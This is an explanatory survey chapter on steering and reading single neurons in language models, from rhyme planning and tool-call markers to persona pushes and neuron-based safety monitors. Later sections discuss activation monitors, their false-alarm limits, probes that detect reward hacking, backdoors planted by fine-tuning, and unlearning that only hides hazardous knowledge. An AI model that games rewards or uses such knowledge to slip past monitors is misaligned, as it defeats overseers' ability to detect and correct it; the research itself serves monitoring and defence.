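The model may also represent a word long before producing it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers examined Haiku using a replacement model, in which a separately trained network of features stands in for the MLP neurons. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

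Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model more likely to end the line with "habit" and also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the next line with the added word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or the method failed to detect the plan.

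"Rabbit" would be a poor next token at the line break, just as "spiders" was in the prompt about webs. The features matter because attention can carry them to later positions, where they shift the probabilities of words such as "like" as well as the final rhyme.

Later studies divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word.

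Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found signs of both forward and backward planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Adding a vector to a model's activations at the end of the first line changed the rhyme. To test for backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have made that rhyme more likely.

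Hanna and Ameisen (2026) are more cautious in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. In the Qwen3 models they tested, they found backward planning in a simpler task, where the model must continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because the next word is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, whereas the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off features for the planned word made "an" less likely. This effect was much weaker when they held the other features fixed, so most of it came through those other features. In couplets, they could steer the larger models to a new rhyme, but the words the models wrote before it didn't make that rhyme more likely.

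Part of the disagreement may come from where the models hold information about the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a different couplet, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The other models depended on the last word of the first line throughout. They may attend back to that word when they need a rhyme, without having selected a rhyming word in advance. Changing the rhyme by intervening at that word, as Maar and colleagues mostly did, is therefore weaker evidence of a plan than changing it at the line break.

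Rhymes are also unusual because the end of the line must meet a condition known from the start. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's predictions of a token eight positions ahead were no better than guessing from word frequencies. None of these experiments tests whether models plan an act such as asking a question. If they do, suppressing the usual opening might have even less effect than in the earlier example, since the model could ask the same question in different words.

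### Actions with a fixed first token

Treating a neuron as a switch is most justified when an action always starts with the same token at a known position. Suppose a model has to answer "Yes" or "No", and "Yes" has a probability of 0.9. Lowering its logit by 2 reduces this to 0.55, and lowering it by 4 reduces it to 0.14, because the model has no other way to word the same answer. If every clarifying question had to begin with one particular token, lowering that token's logit by 2 would have cut how often the model asks one from 80% to 35%, rather than to 65%.

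Developers sometimes create tokens that stand for an action. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains a model to begin each reply with a marker for either refusing or responding, and *Enhancing Function-Calling Capabilities in LLMs* (2024) does the same for using a tool or answering directly. Adding a constant to the refusal marker's logit changes how often the model refuses. But the model has only learned to associate the marker with the kind of reply that follows, so it can still produce the refusal marker and then answer.

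Qwen3 models begin tool calls with a special marker. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this marker in Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, so the marker is the first token of any reply that starts with a call. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept those where the verb decided whether the model called a tool. They then averaged the difference between the paired requests' internal states at layer 24 to get a vector. On 200 new pairs, adding this vector raised the share of "discuss"-type requests that led to a call from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it on the "write"-type requests had the opposite effect.

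The vector had a weaker effect in long conversations with many tools, where the researchers hadn't selected the requests in this way. Adding it produced a call in 70% of the cases where the model would otherwise have replied in text, and subtracting it prevented 37% of calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

The vector's effect also depends on how likely the call already is. With the full prompt, the model's average probability of calling a tool was 85% for neutral requests and 0.4% for "discuss"-type ones. Without the prompt's explanation of the tool-call format, it was less than one in a million even for neutral requests. The vector raised the marker's logit by about 7.4. If nothing else changed, this would raise a probability of 0.4% to about 86%, but one of 0.6 in a million to only about 0.1%. The vector may therefore work as a switch mainly because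 the prompt has already made a tool call plausible.

Besides a vector across the whole residual stream, which is not a neuron, Gong and colleagues tested single features from a network trained to imitate the MLP blocks. On "discuss"-type requests, they set one feature in layer 34 to the value it had for the matching "write"-type request. The model then called the tool 37% of the time, compared with 41% when they replaced the output of the whole block and 6.5% for a control feature. The single feature thus had nearly the effect of its entire block, though it still failed in most cases. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) gives evidence for actual neurons, describing single neurons that switch the output language or turn addition into multiplication.

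Even perfect control of the marker would control only the start of the call. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) could move the tool-call rate of five models from zero to between 82% and 100% with one vector per model in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*. They note that some calls begin partway through a reply, so the probability of the marker at the first position doesn't account for every call. When they steered too strongly, some models produced malformed calls or invented tool names.

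This can happen because Chen and colleagues add their vector at every token position, so it also affects the tokens after the marker. If it lowered the probability of each token in the 40-token call from 0.99 to 0.97, the model would produce the exact call 30% of the time instead of 67%, even if the marker were certain to appear.

The marker also doesn't specify which tool the model will use, since the same token begins a web search and an e-mail. In Chen and colleagues' main model, extra calls mostly went to a suitable tool. With the vector added, 99% of the calls on arithmetic problems went to the calculator, and all of the calls on factual questions went to the search tool. The vector made the model more likely to call a tool, but the rest of the network still determined which one.

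## What happens when one neuron is pushed up or down

The vector that made Qwen3-8B call tools was an average over many pairs of prompts. A single neuron's output vector has the same width, so researchers can add it to the residual stream in the same way. Adding a positive multiple pushes the neuron up, and a negative multiple pushes it down. In 2026, such pushes made one model answer English questions in Chinese and another introduce itself as a smallpox virus. Whether these should be called the neurons for Chinese and for smallpox depends on how large the push was and on what else would have had the same effect.

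### The size of a push

Let r be the residual stream at some position, just after the neuron's layer, and v the neuron's output vector. The push changes the stream to:

r + t × v

In Qwen and Llama models, raising the neuron's activation by t does the same thing, because the activation multiplies v anyway. But t is a poor measure of strength, since some output vectors are much longer than others and the stream's length varies between layers. Liu therefore measures the dose against the length of the stream:

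g = (t × length of v) ÷ length of r

At g = 1, the push is as long as the stream itself.

Later blocks receive a normalised copy of the stream, so its direction matters more than its length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, v is usually almost perpendicular to r. The two vectors then form the short sides of a right triangle, and the new stream is the long side. If r has length 1, the push has length g and the new stream has length √(1 + g²). Liu uses the cosine of the angle between the new stream and v as the measure of alignment. It is the side along v divided by the long side:

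alignment = g ÷ √(1 + g²)

At g = 0.3, this is 0.3 ÷ √1.09, or 0.29. By the same reasoning, normalisation shrinks the original stream to 1 ÷ √(1 + g²) of its former strength.

| Dose g | Alignment | Strength of the original stream after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 89% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 32% |

Liu measured the alignment in six models at a range of doses, and the measurements matched the formula to two decimal places. This confirms that the vectors are nearly perpendicular, but it doesn't show how a push changes the text.

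The formula also leaves out how the stream's extra length affects later updates. Later blocks add updates of roughly the usual size, but at g = 1 the stream is 41% longer, so each update changes the stream's direction less. This makes a strong push harder for later blocks to counteract.

### The control window

A very small push changes nothing visible, and a very large one turns the text into repetition or gibberish. In Liu's account, a push can control a behaviour only if the behaviour flips at a lower alignment than the one at which the text collapses. The range in between is the control window. The clearest examples are switches between two modes:

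| Neuron | Effect of the push | Flips at alignment | Collapses at alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 25, neuron 347 of Qwen3-4B | Answers in Chinese instead of English | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Layer 16, neuron 2493 of Qwen3.5-2B | Multiplies instead of adding | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Layer 19, neuron 13312 of Llama-3.1-8B | Multiplies instead of adding | 0.3–0.4 | 0.84 |

For the language neuron, the window runs from a dose of about 0.34 to about 1.55. Inside it, Qwen3-4B answered all 12 English test questions in Chinese, even when instructed to use only English. With the Llama neuron, the prompt "3+4=" led to "3×4=12". Liu also pushed ten random neurons from each of these two layers at matched doses, and the models still answered in fluent English or added correctly. For these two behaviours, then, the effect depends on which neuron is pushed as well as how hard.

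The language usually changes with the first token, but the multiplication takes longer to appear. It never appeared within the first six tokens, whatever the dose, and emerged around the eighth, so checking only the next token would have missed it. The language switch was also delayed near the lower edge of the window. It took 96 tokens to appear at an alignment of 0.20, but only one at 0.28. The alignment at which a behaviour flips therefore depends on how much of the reply one reads.

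Liu also stopped the push partway through replies. The model mostly went back to adding, but it usually continued in Chinese. When Liu started a reply in Chinese without any push, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, so the text already written is enough to explain the continued Chinese, even if the neuron had not stayed on.

Some equally simple behaviours had no such neuron, as far as Liu could find. Liu looked for a neuron that would make Llama-3.1-8B answer in JSON, a structured data format, instead of ordinary prose, and found none among 1,200 tested directly. Liu then scored all 57,344 neurons in four layers by how much they raised the logits of tokens that open a JSON object, and had the model generate text with the best 24 from each layer. One neuron made half of the replies begin with a brace, but none produced valid JSON on more than a quarter of the prompts, although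 the model could write JSON when asked. These neurons could start a JSON reply but not reliably finish it, as one would expect if an action takes many tokens.

A similar search for a neuron that reverses a sorted list also failed. The few descending lists came from prompts whose first number was already the largest, and pushing any of many unrelated neurons could produce them.

### How much the account predicts

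The control-window rule is close to a definition, as Liu acknowledges. Control means that the behaviour changes while the text stays coherent, so the change has to come before the text becomes incoherent. The rule is informative only if someone can work out either edge of the window before pushing the neuron.

Liu can estimate the upper edge. In tests on 24 random neurons in each of five Qwen and Llama models, the text collapsed at average doses of 1.37 to 1.65, which correspond to alignments of 0.81 to 0.86. The measure of collapse was the share of distinct adjacent word pairs in the output, which falls when the text repeats itself.

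Gemma-3-4B collapsed at a dose of only 0.31, or an alignment of 0.30. The mode switches in the other models flip at about that point, so this leaves hardly any window. Liu attributes the early collapse to a single dimension that accounts for nearly all of the length of Gemma's residual stream. If that dimension accounts for 95% of the squared length, all the others together have only 22% of the length (√0.05), and a push of 0.31 is 1.4 times as long as they are. Measured against the rest of the stream, Gemma would then collapse at about the same dose as the other models. Gemma is the only one of the eight models Liu tested that has such a lopsided stream, so this explanation rests on a single case.

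Gemma-3-4B also normalises the output of each MLP block before adding it to the stream. This limits how far changing one neuron's activation can push the stream. The alignment never exceeded 0.19, however high Liu set the activations of the neurons tested in this model. Adding the neuron's vector directly to the stream avoids this limit, so the two ways of pushing a neuron are not equivalent in Gemma.

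Researchers have also reported single neurons that affect refusals. To test the account on new cases, Liu took fifteen candidates of this kind and predicted, before pushing any of them, whether each would have a control window. Eleven predictions were right, but ten of the neurons had a window, so always guessing "yes" would have got ten right. One extra correct prediction is no real evidence that the method can pick out controllable neurons.

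The predicted position of the upper edge was off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 in the first 80% of the layers. Liu regards this as the main result of the test. Liu could estimate the lower edge only from the type of behaviour and the depth of the layer, and an attempt to predict it from the response to small pushes failed. Pushing two late-layer neurons that Liu had expected to work never changed the behaviour, probably because too few layers remained to act on the push. So one can use the theory to predict roughly how hard a neuron can be pushed before the text breaks, but not whether a weaker push will do anything useful.

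### Why gradient scores can miss these neurons

Pushing each neuron separately is slow, so researchers often rank neurons by gradient. A gradient score estimates how much a tiny change in a neuron's activation would affect an output, such as the logit difference between two tokens. One calculation gives the scores for all neurons.

The language neuron in Qwen3-4B was in the bottom few percent by this measure. Llama's multiplication neuron ranked last by gradient in a group of 61 neurons. Both neurons scored near zero for the behaviour they could control.

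For example, suppose a later ReLU neuron promotes Chinese words and its inputs sum to −2. A small push that raises the sum to −1.9 leaves the neuron's activation at zero, so the gradient is zero, but a large push that raises the sum to 3 also raises the activation to 3. Real activation functions are smoother than ReLU, but the effect of a small push can still be a poor predictor of the effect of a large one. Liu thinks the controlling neurons mostly work this way, by adding vectors that have little immediate effect on the output but that later layers amplify.

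High gradient scores can also mislead. A neuron with a long output vector tends to score highly because each unit of activation moves the residual stream further, but this means that a smaller change in activation makes the text collapse.

Liu found the better candidates by comparing activations on contrasting prompts, then pushed the neurons that differed most. Gradients can still be useful, since Liu limits the claim to gradients of the next token, and a study of investment decisions, discussed below, used gradients to find working neurons in five models. The models in that study chose between the words "buy" and "sell", which is much closer to what a next-token gradient measures.

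### Asking Qwen3-8B who it is

The Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* is the largest published set of single-neuron pushes. It records the model's answers to "Who are you?" when each of its MLP neurons was pushed up and down, one neuron at a time. Without a push, Qwen3-8B answers that it is a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 pushes (3.9%), it answered that it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered that it was the smallpox virus when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

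Every push started at a dose of 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, the software tried 1.0, then 0.75 and 0.5, and kept the reply from the strongest dose that produced a coherent one. These doses correspond to alignments between 0.78 and 0.45, all well above the 0.3 or so at which Liu's mode switches flip. The experiment took 1.89 million replies, or 2.1 per push. Since each push allowed at most three retries, at least 38% of pushes were incoherent at the first dose. The library therefore records what Qwen3-8B says when pushed almost hard enough to make it incoherent, and gentler pushes might produce different replies.

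The replies are also sensitive to details unrelated to the neuron. Changing only how prompts were grouped into batches changed about a third of the replies under strong pushes, presumably because the grouping affects how the computer rounds numbers. Clear personas were more stable. Of 580 rerun in three different batch layouts, 536 (92%) reproduced. Less clear personas may reproduce less often.

Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled all the replies, and no human has checked the labels. The more important limitation is that every reply answers the same question, "Who are you?" That question invites a reply beginning "I am a", so a neuron that promotes words about disease in any context could make the model claim to be a disease. If the same neuron were pushed when the model was asked for a recipe, the model might write about food poisoning. Determining whether the neuron promotes a topic or an identity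 would require pushing it on other prompts.

A model's description of itself can also change without any push to a neuron. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) studied eight open models with and without the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. With the template, the models used more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases such as "I feel". In three of the models, a direction in the activations controlled the disclaimers, while a random direction of the same size had little effect. Maczan concludes that one shouldn't take a model's self-description literally. Since formatting alone can change how a model talks about itself, it is not very surprising that a strong push to a neuron can change the identity it claims.

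In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen repeated the experiment on Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. The personas in its replies included an Egyptian sin-cleanser and a water-hen, so strange personas are not unique to Qwen. But Breen tested a sample of neurons and concentrated on layers that looked promising, so according to the site, the results can't show how common such personas are.

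### A neuron that makes a character more distant

A persona is easy to recognise, but a change in manner is harder to separate from a general loss of quality, because a reply can seem cold when it is only vague. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) tried to separate the two in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*. They wanted to make a fictional texting partner, played by Qwen3.5-4B, more guarded or more eager on demand.

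The first four single-neuron recipes tested came from Neuronary, an online catalogue. The "Partner" neuron inserted words such as "partner" into the replies, and "Sleepy" added talk of sleep. "Second Guesser" made the model echo the prompt or drop out of character, and "Secret obsession" led to repetitive, incoherent text. None produced the intended manner at the dose tested. The first two still did roughly what their names suggest, which shows that a neuron can insert a topic without producing the behaviour a person might associate with it.

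Chawla and Dhiman then wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages and compared the model's activations on the two sets. After some trial and error, this led them to neuron 7515 in layer 9. They pushed it at every token position and had three language models rate how distant the replies were, from 1 to 5, without knowing which replies came from which condition. The ranges cover the averages from the three raters, and for the random neurons also the differences between neurons:

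| Condition | Average distance |
|---|---|
| No push | 1.08–1.17 |
| Three random layer-9 neurons, dose 0.3 | 1.17–2.00 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.58–2.96 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.08–3.29 |

All three raters gave neuron 7515 a clearly higher score than any of the random neurons. But the highest-scoring random neuron still raised the distance 38% to 48% as much as neuron 7515 did at the same dose, depending on the rater. Without this comparison, someone could have credited neuron 7515 with the whole effect, when part of it comes from simply disturbing the model.

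Three random neurons are also a very small sample from a layer of 9,216. If neuron 7515 were an ordinary neuron, it would have had a one in four chance of scoring highest of the four. The size of the gap is better evidence than the ranking, but many other neurons in the layer may work equally well.

A stronger test reversed the push between messages on a schedule. Of the 24 planned changes of mood, raters saw the replies move in the planned direction 18 to 21 times and in the opposite direction once or twice. With a random neuron on the same schedule, the replies moved in the planned direction 7 to 9 times and in the opposite direction 7 to 12 times. General damage to the text could make every reply seem colder, but it would be unlikely to make the mood follow the schedule. The effect came mainly from colder replies on "cold" turns, since replies on "warm" turns were about as warm as without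 a push.

The push also had side effects. When asked "what is 9 times 6", the character sometimes replied "Who cares about math". It gave the correct answer in one of three trials at a dose of 0.3 and two of three at 0.4, compared with all three without a push and eight of nine when random neurons were pushed instead. This could be part of being distant or a separate side effect. Coherence ratings also fell, from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6. Answer quality hardly changed on ordinary tasks without the character.

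The useful range was much narrower than Liu's figures suggest. At a dose of 0.5, replies became vaguer instead of colder, and pushing a random neuron down by 0.5 made the text collapse. In Liu's tests on the same model, collapse came at 1.65 on average. The two experiments pushed different neurons and judged coherence differently, and text can become incoherent long before it starts repeating. Liu's upper limit is therefore better understood as the point where text breaks down completely than as the point where it stops being acceptable.

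Even inside this range, the neuron doesn't determine the character's mood. At a dose of 0.3, one reply to news of a job offer still began "OMG that's insane". A human reviewer compared pairs of replies without knowing their source, and in many pairs judged the two replies about equally distant.

### A neuron that shifts investment decisions

In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave five open models equal amounts of good and bad news about each of 427 companies and asked them whether to buy or sell the stock. They scored each model's bias from −1 (always sell) to 1 (always buy). Qwen3-8B scored 0.575, meaning it chose to buy 79% of the time.

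To find a neuron for each model, Park and colleagues first used gradients to narrow down the candidates. They then used half of the companies to work out how far to push each candidate to reach a given bias, and tested the same push on the other half. In Qwen3-8B, they chose neuron 4099 in layer 23. Lowering its activation by 11.44 brought the bias score to −0.01 and changed 30% of the decisions.

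In all five models, the score rose or fell steadily as the push increased. It could cover almost the full range, from always selling to always buying, in every model except DeepSeek-R1-14B, which reasons before deciding. Gemma-4-12B could cover this range even though Liu's tests had found a limit on the effect of single neurons in its smaller predecessor. Perhaps a choice between two words needs only a small push, or perhaps the limit is looser in the newer model.

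When the researchers varied the balance of good and bad news, the pushed Qwen3-8B responded about as strongly as before, but it took more good news for the model to recommend buying. In the five models, none of the scores on seven tests of general and financial ability fell by more than 1.6 percentage points. These tests used fairly mild settings, with target biases between −0.3 and 0.3.

A second experiment had Qwen3-8B research companies by searching transcripts of their earnings calls. Pushing the neuron increased the emphasis on bad news by 88% in the model's search queries and by 74% in its memos, so the push affected the actions before the decision as well as the final word. Reaching a neutral balance in this task took a push of −34.42, three times as large as in the first experiment. A third task, with long documents, used −42.34, though its aim was a pessimistic analysis rather than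 a neutral one. A setting that works for one task can therefore be far off for another, even with the same model and neuron.

Park and colleagues report no results for random neurons. They also give the pushes in units of activation without the length of the stream, so we cannot place the pushes on Liu's scale. Many other neurons may shift the decisions in the same way. At least some do, since four more candidates in Qwen3-8B also controlled the bias, three of them over the full range.

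### From what a push causes to what a neuron stands for

These experiments show that pushing a single neuron can have a specific, repeatable effect. It is much less certain whether the neuron stands for that effect when the model runs normally.

The push may be far larger than any that occurs naturally. If a neuron's strongest activation in ordinary text contributes 5% of the stream's length, for example, a dose of 0.5 is ten times as large. Most of the neurons Liu studied had an alignment near zero before the push, although a few started as high as 0.24 or 0.36, and the mode switches needed about 0.3. In normal use, many neurons may each contribute a little to the switch into Chinese, and a large push to one of them could reproduce their combined effect.

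A push from outside also applies whether or not the context would normally activate the neuron. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a context-gated steering vector, and the push keeps the vector but removes the gate. The push can also add the vector with a sign that rarely occurs. The "John" neuron in Llama is strongly active only with a negative sign, so pushing it up would mostly show what happens when the model receives the opposite of the neuron's usual contribution. The Neuron Persona Library pushes every neuron in both directions, so some of its personas may come from a direction the model seldom uses.

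In the library, pushing a random neuron gives a persona about one time in 26, which is a fairly high baseline. If the rate were the same in every layer, someone who tried 50 random pushes would have an 86% chance of finding at least one persona. A striking persona is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is special, unless the experimenter predicted that particular persona in advance.

Benson's *These neurons control territorial claims* shows that pushing any one of 14 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B changes which country the model names as the owner of various regions. Benson chose ten prompts for each neuron to make its influence visible. These prompts show that the answers can change, but a neuron that makes the model less certain about everything, or more likely to name certain countries whatever the question, could have the same effect. Testing the same neurons on questions about the capitals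 of undisputed countries would help rule out these explanations.

Even a neuron that reliably switches on a behaviour doesn't have to contain that behaviour. When Llama's multiplication neuron turns "3+4=" into "3×4=12", it adds the same vector as it would for "5+6=", so other parts of the model must work out the product. Liu concludes that such neurons select a behaviour that the rest of the network carries out. This conclusion is based on only a handful of neurons, but it would explain why changing one neuron's activation can have such an elaborate effect, and why not every behaviour has such a neuron.

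The evidence that a neuron has a particular meaning is stronger when its normal activity matches the effect of pushing it. There is some evidence of this kind for Chawla and Dhiman's neuron, whose activation differed between guarded and eager replies before anyone pushed it, though only in eight pairs that they had written themselves. There is more for the " an" neuron in GPT-2, whose activation tracked the model's predictions in ordinary text. The patching experiment also moved that neuron only within its natural range, so an unnaturally strong push can't explain the result.

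## What a neuron-triggered control would need

An operator who wants to stop a chatbot from helping with password cracking might look for a neuron that is active on such requests. Using that neuron as a control requires a trigger and an actuator. The trigger compares the neuron's activation with a threshold. When the activation crosses the threshold, the actuator intervenes, for example by adding a steering vector, blocking a tool call or passing the conversation to a person.

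In a sense, a neuron already has a trigger in its input weights and an actuator in its output vector. Training produced that pairing because it helped the model predict text, but an engineer can take the trigger from one neuron and the actuator from another, or from no neuron at all.

An edit to a small model in late 2026 happens to show the two parts side by side. Qwen3.5-0.8B tended to get stuck repeating itself on maths problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved its performance by writing a short program that changed some of its MLP output weights, without any training. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows that the edit amounts to a push along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations:

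change to the block's output = (sensing vector · activations) × fixed direction

This is a neuron without its activation function. The sensing vector acts as a gradual trigger with no threshold, and the fixed direction is the actuator. Astra had built that direction from short made-up texts with and without repetition. ZhiW kept the direction and trained only the sensing vector, which improved the edit further, so working on the two parts separately can help.

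A neuron-triggered control needs a trigger that catches most of the cases it is meant for and rarely goes off in others, and an actuator that has the intended effect with acceptable side effects. Both have to keep working in conversations unlike the ones their designer tested, after fine-tuning (further training), and after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory.

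### Rare events and false alarms

False alarms are the hardest of these conditions to meet when the event is rare. Say one message in 10,000 asks for help with password cracking, and the trigger goes off on 95% of those messages and on 5% of all others. In a million messages:

| | Messages | Trigger goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Password cracking | 100 | 95 |
| Everything else | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are right, or 0.19%. In general:

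share of alarms that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (how common the event is), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be correct at this base rate, f must fall from 5% to 0.0095%, or about one false alarm per 10,500 ordinary messages. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, f must fall to about one in 95,000.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. For example, a neuron's strongest activation in each message might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 on ordinary messages and 3.29 on password requests. A threshold halfway between the two averages gives the rates above, catching 95% of the requests with false alarms on 5% of ordinary messages. Raising the threshold to 3.73 cuts the false-alarm rate to just under 0.01% but catches only 33% of the requests. To catch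 95% of them at that threshold, the averages would have to be 5.4 standard deviations apart.

The requirement looks even stricter per token, because a neuron has one activation at every token position. If a message has 500 tokens and any of them can set off the alarm, a false-alarm rate of 0.0095% per message means about one false alarm in five million tokens. (This treats the tokens as independent. Neighbouring tokens tend to activate the same neurons, so the real requirement is somewhat looser.)

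Checking such a rate also takes a lot of text. Even if a test on ordinary messages produces no false alarms, the tester needs about 30,000 messages to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%. A demonstration on a few hundred examples can't distinguish a usable trigger from one that produces too many false alarms.

How much this matters depends on what each alarm triggers. A 5% false-alarm rate would be terrible if each alarm blocked the user, but it could be fine if each alarm only started a slower, more careful check. That check would have to cover about 50,000 messages instead of a million. If it caught 95% of the real cases among them and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others, 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain.

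This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, gave this as a reason to be interested in classifiers that read a model's activations. The classifiers' failures might not be strongly correlated with those of system prompts or fine-tuning, so a developer could add the classifiers to existing safeguards.

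### How well neurons detect things

Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons in open-weight models could detect harmful text without labelled examples. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and Jacobian lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

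Keyword search is a weak baseline, since anyone can get around a list of words by paraphrasing. The result is still useful, because developers lack labelled examples when a new kind of misuse appears. But a ranking of methods doesn't show whether any of them reaches a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. A neuron could comfortably beat keyword search even if nearly all its alarms were false.

It isn't surprising that trained classifiers usually win. The standard kind is a probe, often a logistic regression:

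probability of the event = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w · x + c)))

The vector x holds the model's activations at some layer, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant c to fit the labelled examples. If x lists the activations of a layer's neurons, the probe could put all its weight on the best neuron, so with enough examples it should do at least about as well as that neuron.

A probe can also combine neurons whose errors differ. If each neuron separated password requests from ordinary messages by one standard deviation, and their errors were independent, 29 of them together would reach the 5.4 standard deviations needed above, because separation grows with the square root of the number of neurons. Real neurons share many of their errors, so the probe would need more than 29, and even using all of them might not be enough. A probe could also learn to give negative weights to neurons that respond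 to the Gospels, so that the "John" neuron doesn't trigger it during Bible study.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes trained probes that detect reward hacking as it happens. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The paper reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour.

The main alternative is to have a language model read the text and say whether something is wrong. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) treats this and probing as the two common approaches and compares variants and combinations of them. A prompted monitor needs no labelled examples and can follow a complicated definition of harm. But reading the text works less well when the text leaves out what matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives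 this as a reason Anthropic is putting more work into monitors that read activations. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

A trigger that reads activations can also act early. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) used a set of "safety neurons" to predict whether a reply would contain harmful content before the model had generated any of the reply. That leaves time to steer the model towards a different reply, whereas a classifier that reads the finished reply can only withhold it.

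Developers can also give a classifier sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations. The 2024 post tried this for text about biological weapons and found advantages in a few scenarios. It also warned that features add a lot of complexity, and that raw activations, a strong baseline, might be the better choice where performance matters most.

The trigger's threshold has to suit the way the neuron behaves. Many searches for language-specific neurons count a neuron as active if its activation is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this misses neurons that are always positive but much higher in one language than in the others, and neurons that set a language apart through negative values. The paper's method compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations for each pair of languages and measures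 the area they share, which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

In Llama-3.1-8B, picking neurons by overlap made the biggest difference for English. Ablating the English neurons picked by two older methods did not measurably worsen the model's predictions of English text. Ablating those picked by overlap raised the loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell to 23% of its original value. Some of these neurons distinguish English through negative activations, so a trigger that requires a high positive value would never go off.

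### When the model or the text changes

A threshold far out in the tail of a distribution is fragile. In the bell-curve example, if activations on ordinary messages rose by only 0.3 standard deviations, the false-alarm rate would triple, from just under 0.01% to 0.03%. A new system prompt, a different language or rounding from quantisation could plausibly cause a shift of that size. Such a shift is easy to check for by running the same ordinary messages through the model before and after the change, and the threshold can be reset if necessary. It is harder to prepare for kinds of text that nobody thought to include in those messages.

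The evidence on fine-tuning is more encouraging. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. If this holds generally, a description of a neuron should still apply after further training. But fine-tuning can still change when and how strongly a neuron is active, and a threshold depends on both.

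These comparisons were useful because fine-tuning had changed the models. Researchers had deliberately given some of them a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Others had picked up broadly bad behaviour from narrow training, or traits from training data that seemed unrelated to them. Looking at which neurons differed from the original model helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

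Shone and Dunlap also studied unlearning, training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and where the forgetting generalised to new questions, the mechanism resembled a backdoor. Such training seems to install a control with a trigger that responds to hazardous questions and an actuator that lowers the model's accuracy on them, leaving the facts in place. The model might still correctly answer a hazardous question that the trigger misses.

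A control built for one model has to be rebuilt for another, because neuron 4099 in one model is unrelated to neuron 4099 in the other, and the best place to intervene also differs. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered two open models towards a long list of character traits. The best layer was most often layer 20 in one model and layer 15 in the other. The second model was also harder to steer towards personality traits that were easy to bring out in the first, although both could readily be made more sarcastic or sycophantic.

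### Good detectors that steer badly

The neuron that best detects a behaviour is often not the best place to change it. A thermometer shows a room's temperature, but warming the thermometer doesn't heat the room. Changing a behaviour requires an activation that later layers use to produce it, while detecting the behaviour only requires an activation that goes along with it.

*Detection Is Not Enough*, a project on Gemma 3 4B, examined this gap, starting from earlier work on neurons associated with hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact). A classifier using 38 neurons correctly labeled 76.5% of held-out examples. Because hallucinations are common, this accuracy is more useful than it would be for a rare error. If a fifth of answers were hallucinated and the classifier were equally accurate on hallucinated and other answers, about 45% of its alarms would be right.

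These neurons also worked, at least weakly, as an actuator. Changing them raised the model's score by 4.5 percentage points on FaithEval, a test of how closely a model follows the text it is given. Changing random neurons had no such effect.

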